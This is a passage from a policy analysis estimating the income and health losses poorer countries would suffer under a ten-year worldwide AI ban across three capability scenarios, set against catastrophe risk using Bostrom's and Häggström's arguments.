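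In 2009, rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. They first reached that sum in 2022, and most of the public money was loans. COVAX, the programme to share Covid vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half of them on time.

The $1.5 billion from donors for pneumococcal vaccines worked better because they committed it in advance and paid only for vaccines that met an agreed standard. Countries negotiating a ban could do the same for narrow AI by setting aside a fixed sum before the ban took effect and paying for each tool shown to work in ordinary clinics, farms or schools.

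## Adding up the loss

The loss to poorer countries from a ban depends above all on how far AI would have advanced without one. The estimates below apply the loss formula to a worldwide ban from 2027 to 2036 in three imagined worlds. In the little-progress world, general AI stays about as capable as it is today. In the assistant world, it becomes much better at helping people with their work but does not replace most of them. In the automation world, machines take over most work, including physical work.

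The estimates cover the 5.4 billion people in poorer countries other than China, because the catch-up model used for the automation world treats China as a leading economy.

### Inputs for the two milder worlds

Where a cell has two figures, the input moves from the first to the second in equal steps between 2027 and 2036. Uptake follows the middle path, changing at a constant rate between one date and the next.

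| Input | Little-progress world | Assistant world | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.4 billion | 5.4 billion | Measured |
| Average income in 2027 | $4,200 | $4,200 | Measured, rounded |
| Income growth without AI | 2.5% a year | 2.5% a year | Assumed |
| Share of people reached | 4% → 24% | 4% → 24% | Assumed |
| Income gain at full use | 8% | 8% → 24% | 8% modelled, the rise assumed |
| Clinic visits per person | 2 a year | 2 a year | Assumed |
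| Health gain at full use, per 1,000 visits | 1 DALY | 1 → 3 DALYs | Assumed |
| Retained share under a freeze | 100% → 90% | 100% → 40% | Assumed |
| Retained share under a withdrawal | 50% | 50% → 25% | Assumed |

The 8% comes from the IMF's high-adoption forecast for sub-Saharan Africa, in which AI raises output by 4% after ten years. On the high uptake path, general AI would reach half of its potential beneficiaries by then, so a 4% gain implies 8% at full use. That may be too low for middle-income countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

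The health figure of one DALY per 1,000 patients is much weaker. Rough conversions from the clinic studies gave 0.05 in Kenya and 17 in Nigeria, so the figure is 20 times the Kenyan result and a seventeenth of the Nigerian one.

The retained share under a withdrawal is lower than the central guesses for farming (73%) and schooling (68%) because narrow tools are less suited to office work and to patients who don't know what kind of problem they have.

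In 2036, the last year of a freeze in the assistant world, for example, these 5.4 billion people would earn about $28.3 trillion without AI. The freeze would cost them $28.3 trillion × 24% gain × 24% reached × 60% not retained, or about $980 billion. Discounted at 4% a year, that is about $690 billion.

| World and ban | Income lost over ten years, discounted | Per person | Health lost |
|---|---|---|---|
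| Little progress, freeze | $0.15 trillion | $27 | 1 million DALYs |
| Little progress, withdrawal | $1.1 trillion | $210 | 7 million DALYs |
| Assistant, freeze | $2.2 trillion | $410 | 15 million DALYs |
| Assistant, withdrawal | $3.5 trillion | $650 | 23 million DALYs |

In the little-progress world, poorer countries would lose nearly eight times as much from a withdrawal as from a freeze, because almost all the value is in models that already exist. In the assistant world, they would lose only about 1.6 times as much, because they would miss out on the better models under either ban.

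### How income becomes lives

Adding income to health requires an exchange rate. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains the rate behind the catch-up model. The funder values a healthy year of life as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people, rich or poor, for one year. The catch-up model counts a life as 33 healthy years, so one "life-equivalent" equals a 1% rise in income for 6,600 people for one year.

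A life-equivalent can consist entirely of lost income, with no deaths. If 6,600 farmers who earn $500 a year each earned $5 less for one year, their combined loss of $33,000 would count as one life-equivalent, even if they all lived to old age. Coefficient Giving is valuing extra income in this way when it equates a year of faster adoption with saving 115 million lives, not predicting 115 million fewer deaths.

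The exchange rate between averting deaths and raising incomes is a value judgement, though it has some support. The charity evaluator GiveWell values averting a death as much as doubling 100 people's consumption for a year, and Coefficient Giving's rate works out to about 95 people. GiveWell based its ratio partly on a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who put more weight on averting deaths than its own staff had. GiveWell warns that there is little research on how people in poorer countries weigh income against health.

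Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more healthy year. Across that range, the 115 million figure would vary from 23 million to 460 million.

### The automation world

In the catch-up model, growth in poorer countries takes off ten years after it does in the leading economies. A worldwide ban would delay the leading economies too. If a ten-year ban began just as their takeoff would have started, poorer countries would wait 20 years for their own takeoff instead of ten.

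The table applies the equations in the technical note by Latham-Proença to both cases.

| Years after the takeoff would have begun | Income per person without a ban | Income per person with a ten-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,390 | $5,390 |
| 15 | $6,380 | $6,110 |
| 20 | $9,710 | $6,920 |
| 25 | $21,800 | $8,190 |
| 35 | $138,000 | $27,900 |

In this model, all of the loss comes after the ban ends. Even with the ban, average income in year 35 is more than six times today's, so a large part of the loss is that people are comfortable instead of rich.

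The figure of 115 million life-equivalents is the value of shortening the lag from ten years to nine. The note shows that other years of lag have different values, so multiplying 115 million by ten to get 1.15 billion does not give the correct loss.

| Part of the lag | Welfare loss, counted to year 25 | Average per year of lag |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 years | 1.12 billion life-equivalents | 225 million |
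| Years 6 to 10 | 740 million | 147 million |
| Years 11 to 20 | 430 million | 43 million |

Latham-Proença counts losses over only 25 years. A country that has already waited 20 years has few years left in the count, so each extra year of delay appears to add little. With this cutoff, the loss from a ten-year ban is about 430 million life-equivalents, or roughly $120 trillion in discounted income. Continuing the same equations to year 35, when the gap stops widening, raises the loss to about 2.1 billion life-equivalents. The simple multiplication gives a different result from both.

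No end date is clearly right, because the loss after year 35 depends on what happens to growth. Coefficient Giving's post describes four possibilities. If growth stays high everywhere, a fivefold gap remains, and the ban adds at least 130 million life-equivalents to the loss every year. The gap eventually closes if the boost fades first in the leading economies, or if poorer countries start to grow faster than the leaders. It keeps widening if growth accelerates without limit.

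A ten-year ban might also delay the boost by more or less than ten years. If poorer countries spent the decade building power stations and training engineers, their lag could shrink. If governments extended the ban or investors lost interest in AI, the delay would be longer.

The next table gives each world's total loss in life-equivalents. The automation world's total includes the assistant world's losses during the ban, because the catch-up model gives poorer countries no benefit from AI in those years.

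| World | Freeze | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Little progress | 0.6 million | 4 million |
| Assistant | 8 million | 13 million |
| Automation, counted to year 25 | About 440 million | About 445 million |
| Automation, counted to year 35 | About 2.1 billion | About 2.1 billion |

### Which inputs matter most

The choice of world affects the loss far more than any other input. The loss under a freeze is more than 700 times larger in the automation world than in the little-progress world, even counting only through year 25. Within the assistant world, changing one input at a time has these effects on lost income.

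| Change | Freeze | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| Low uptake path | $0.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| High uptake path | $4.5 trillion | $7.2 trillion |
| Income gain halved | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Income gain doubled | $4.4 trillion | $7.0 trillion |
| More retained (70% by 2036 under a freeze; 80% falling to 60% under a withdrawal) | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
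| Less retained (20% by 2036 under a freeze; 30% falling to 10% under a withdrawal) | $2.9 trillion | $4.4 trillion |

Uptake and the size of the gain affect the estimated loss about equally. If all three inputs were wrong in the same direction, the loss under a freeze could be as low as $0.2 trillion or as high as $12 trillion.

Health makes up only about 5% of the total loss in the two milder worlds, but that share depends on the guess of one DALY per 1,000 visits. If the Nigerian figure of 17 were right, the health loss under a withdrawal in the assistant world would be about 390 million DALYs, or 12 million life-equivalents, which is roughly equal to the income loss. A large trial that measured patients' health over several years would therefore improve the estimate more than another survey of chatbot use.

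In the automation world, a ban would cost far less if machines eventually took over only half of the remaining tasks.

### Counting each gain once

People with more money buy better food, cleaner water and medicine, so part of the value of income is the health it buys. Adding those health gains to the income that paid for them would count them twice. GiveWell avoids this in its benchmark for cash transfers by counting what people buy and leaving out any fall in deaths.

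The estimates above follow a similar rule, counting under health only the illness and death that better advice in clinics would prevent if income stayed the same. A healthier worker's extra wages count as income, and the extra healthy years count as health. Valuing a DALY partly by lost wages would count those wages twice.

The total doesn't count farming gains or higher test scores separately. The IMF's 4% already includes better advice for farmers. Most of the economic value of higher test scores would come as higher wages after the pupils left school, so adding it to a long-run income forecast would count those wages twice.

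Adding up the loss takes the most care in the automation world, where the value of growth may already include some health benefits. It includes the benefit of a new tuberculosis drug if growth lets a country buy the drug, but not if donors would have supplied it anyway.

### Bostrom's model of delay

The estimates so far assume that no catastrophe happens. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs the risk of catastrophe against the harm of waiting, counting only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

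The simplest version of the calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and most disease, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, building it raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

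A second version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk:

**best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here *p₀* is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if launched today, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces that chance. The yearly chance of dying is *m₀* before the launch (2.5%) and *m₁* after a successful one (0.07%). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table, from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

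| Risk if launched today | Best delay | Best delay with future years discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Under this model, a ten-year ban is about right for someone who puts the risk at 50%, and much too long for someone who puts it at 5%. The delays are short because they end while the risk is still high. Without discounting, every delay in the table ends when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because another year of research would then save fewer expected years of life than ageing and disease would take.

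The result depends mostly on the promised cure for ageing. When the risk is small, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about 2.4 percentage points. If success extended remaining life to only 60 years, a cut of about 0.8 points would be enough.

### Extra weight on the worse off

Many ethicists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours less delay. People who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain from a risky early launch, and those who are old or sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one.

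Bostrom argues that people in poorer countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are young and so might seem able to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap shrinks once the comparison accounts for age, but it doesn't disappear.

A better objection is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. If so, the old have little to gain from superintelligence, while the young could lose most of a normal life, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. But anyone who accepts it would have a particular reason to favour delay for the young populations of many poorer countries.

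Bostrom's model also assumes that everyone benefits as soon as a launch succeeds. The catch-up model suggests that poorer countries would wait about ten years for the economic gains, while a catastrophe would reach them immediately.

### Häggström's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model's starting point ignores future generations, whom he and many other people care about. He also objects that it measures people's well-being rather than their preferences. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

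Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks companies should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Since most people live in poorer countries, this would give those countries a large say. A ban imposed by a few powerful governments would raise the same problem, because a Kenyan clinic that lost its chatbot would not have consented to it.

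Bostrom writes that the model leaves out important factors and supports no particular policy. It is best read as an account of what people alive today could lose through delay if superintelligence would cure ageing, and it cannot show that the gamble would be acceptable.

### Setting the loss beside the risk

A simpler calculation uses the catch-up model, in which poorer countries lose the equivalent of 115 million lives from a year's delay, or about 2% of the 5.4 billion people in the model. If a life-equivalent counts the same as a life, the delay's benefit equals this loss when it cuts the chance of everyone's death by about two percentage points, for example from 10% to 8%. Bostrom's model gives a similar figure, but only by coincidence, because it counts deaths from ageing and disease while the catch-up model counts lost income.

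To break even, a ten-year freeze would have to cut risk by about 0.01 percentage points in the little-progress world and 0.15 points in the assistant world. In the automation world, it would have to cut risk by about 8 points if the count stops at year 25, and 39 points if it runs to year 35.

The benefits lost to a ban should be compared with the risk it removes in the same world, because large benefits and large dangers tend to occur together. An AI that can run a whole economy is far more likely to be able to overpower people than one that is only a little better than today's. Suppose someone gives the automation world a 20% chance, and thinks a ban would cut the risk there by 10 points and have no effect on it elsewhere. The ban is worthwhile in the automation world, because 10 points is more than the 8 needed to justify it there. It would be a mistake to compare those 8 points with the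 average cut across all worlds, which is only 2 points, and conclude that the ban isn't worthwhile.

The break-even point also depends on the value of a healthy year. Across the published range of values, the cut needed to justify one year's delay runs from 0.4 to 8.5 points. Counting a cure for ageing would raise the required cut, while counting future generations would lower it, possibly by a lot, because extinction would prevent them from living.

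The calculation also assumes that a ban makes people safer, but Bostrom lists ways it might not. Developers could move to less cooperative countries or secret military programmes. Chips and methods could keep improving during the ban, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the ban ended. A ban could also become permanent by default, which would make both the protection and the loss much larger than under a ten-year ban.

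### Harms avoided and other omissions

General AI could harm poorer countries in ways that no estimate above subtracts. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, describe six such harms:

- weaker economies, as automation reduces demand for cheap labour
- deadlier wars
- repressive governments that are harder to remove
- manipulation of the public on a new scale
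- further loss of local cultures
- a catastrophe caused by AI that people cannot control.

They argue that poorer countries are especially exposed because many have weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies built on low-wage exports. Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. They cite Myanmar as a precedent for technology spreading faster than institutions can adapt. The share of people online there rose from under 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. Internet access gave people information and new ways to earn money, but some used social media to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence.

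Abungu and colleagues do not estimate the size of these harms, but they expect them to grow as AI becomes more capable. A freeze would therefore prevent more of the future harm than of the present harm. Neither ban would prevent all of the harm, since governments can use narrow AI for surveillance and weapons. The break-even calculation already includes the catastrophe on the list, so subtracting it from the loss too would count it twice.

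In the little-progress world, poorer countries would lose about 0.6 million life-equivalents under a freeze, so they would be better off overall if it prevented wars that would have killed more than 600,000 people. In the automation world, a freeze would have to prevent harms hundreds of times larger to offset the loss.

The totals also leave out several other things:

- **New medicines.** Most would arrive after the ban. A one-in-four chance of a ten-year delay to a better tuberculosis treatment would add about 260,000 expected deaths, and other diseases would add more.
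- **Schooling after the ban.** Pupils who learned less between 2027 and 2036 could earn less for decades.
- **China.** Its 1.4 billion people would lose too, and probably sooner.
- **Trade and investment.** The catch-up model has no exports, migration or foreign capital, any of which could narrow or widen the gap.
- **Inequality within countries.** An average income of $21,800 could mean broad prosperity, or a few owners of machines and many people with little work.
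- **Compensation.** Money for narrow tools, vaccines or cash transfers would reduce the loss, if the countries that wanted the ban paid it.
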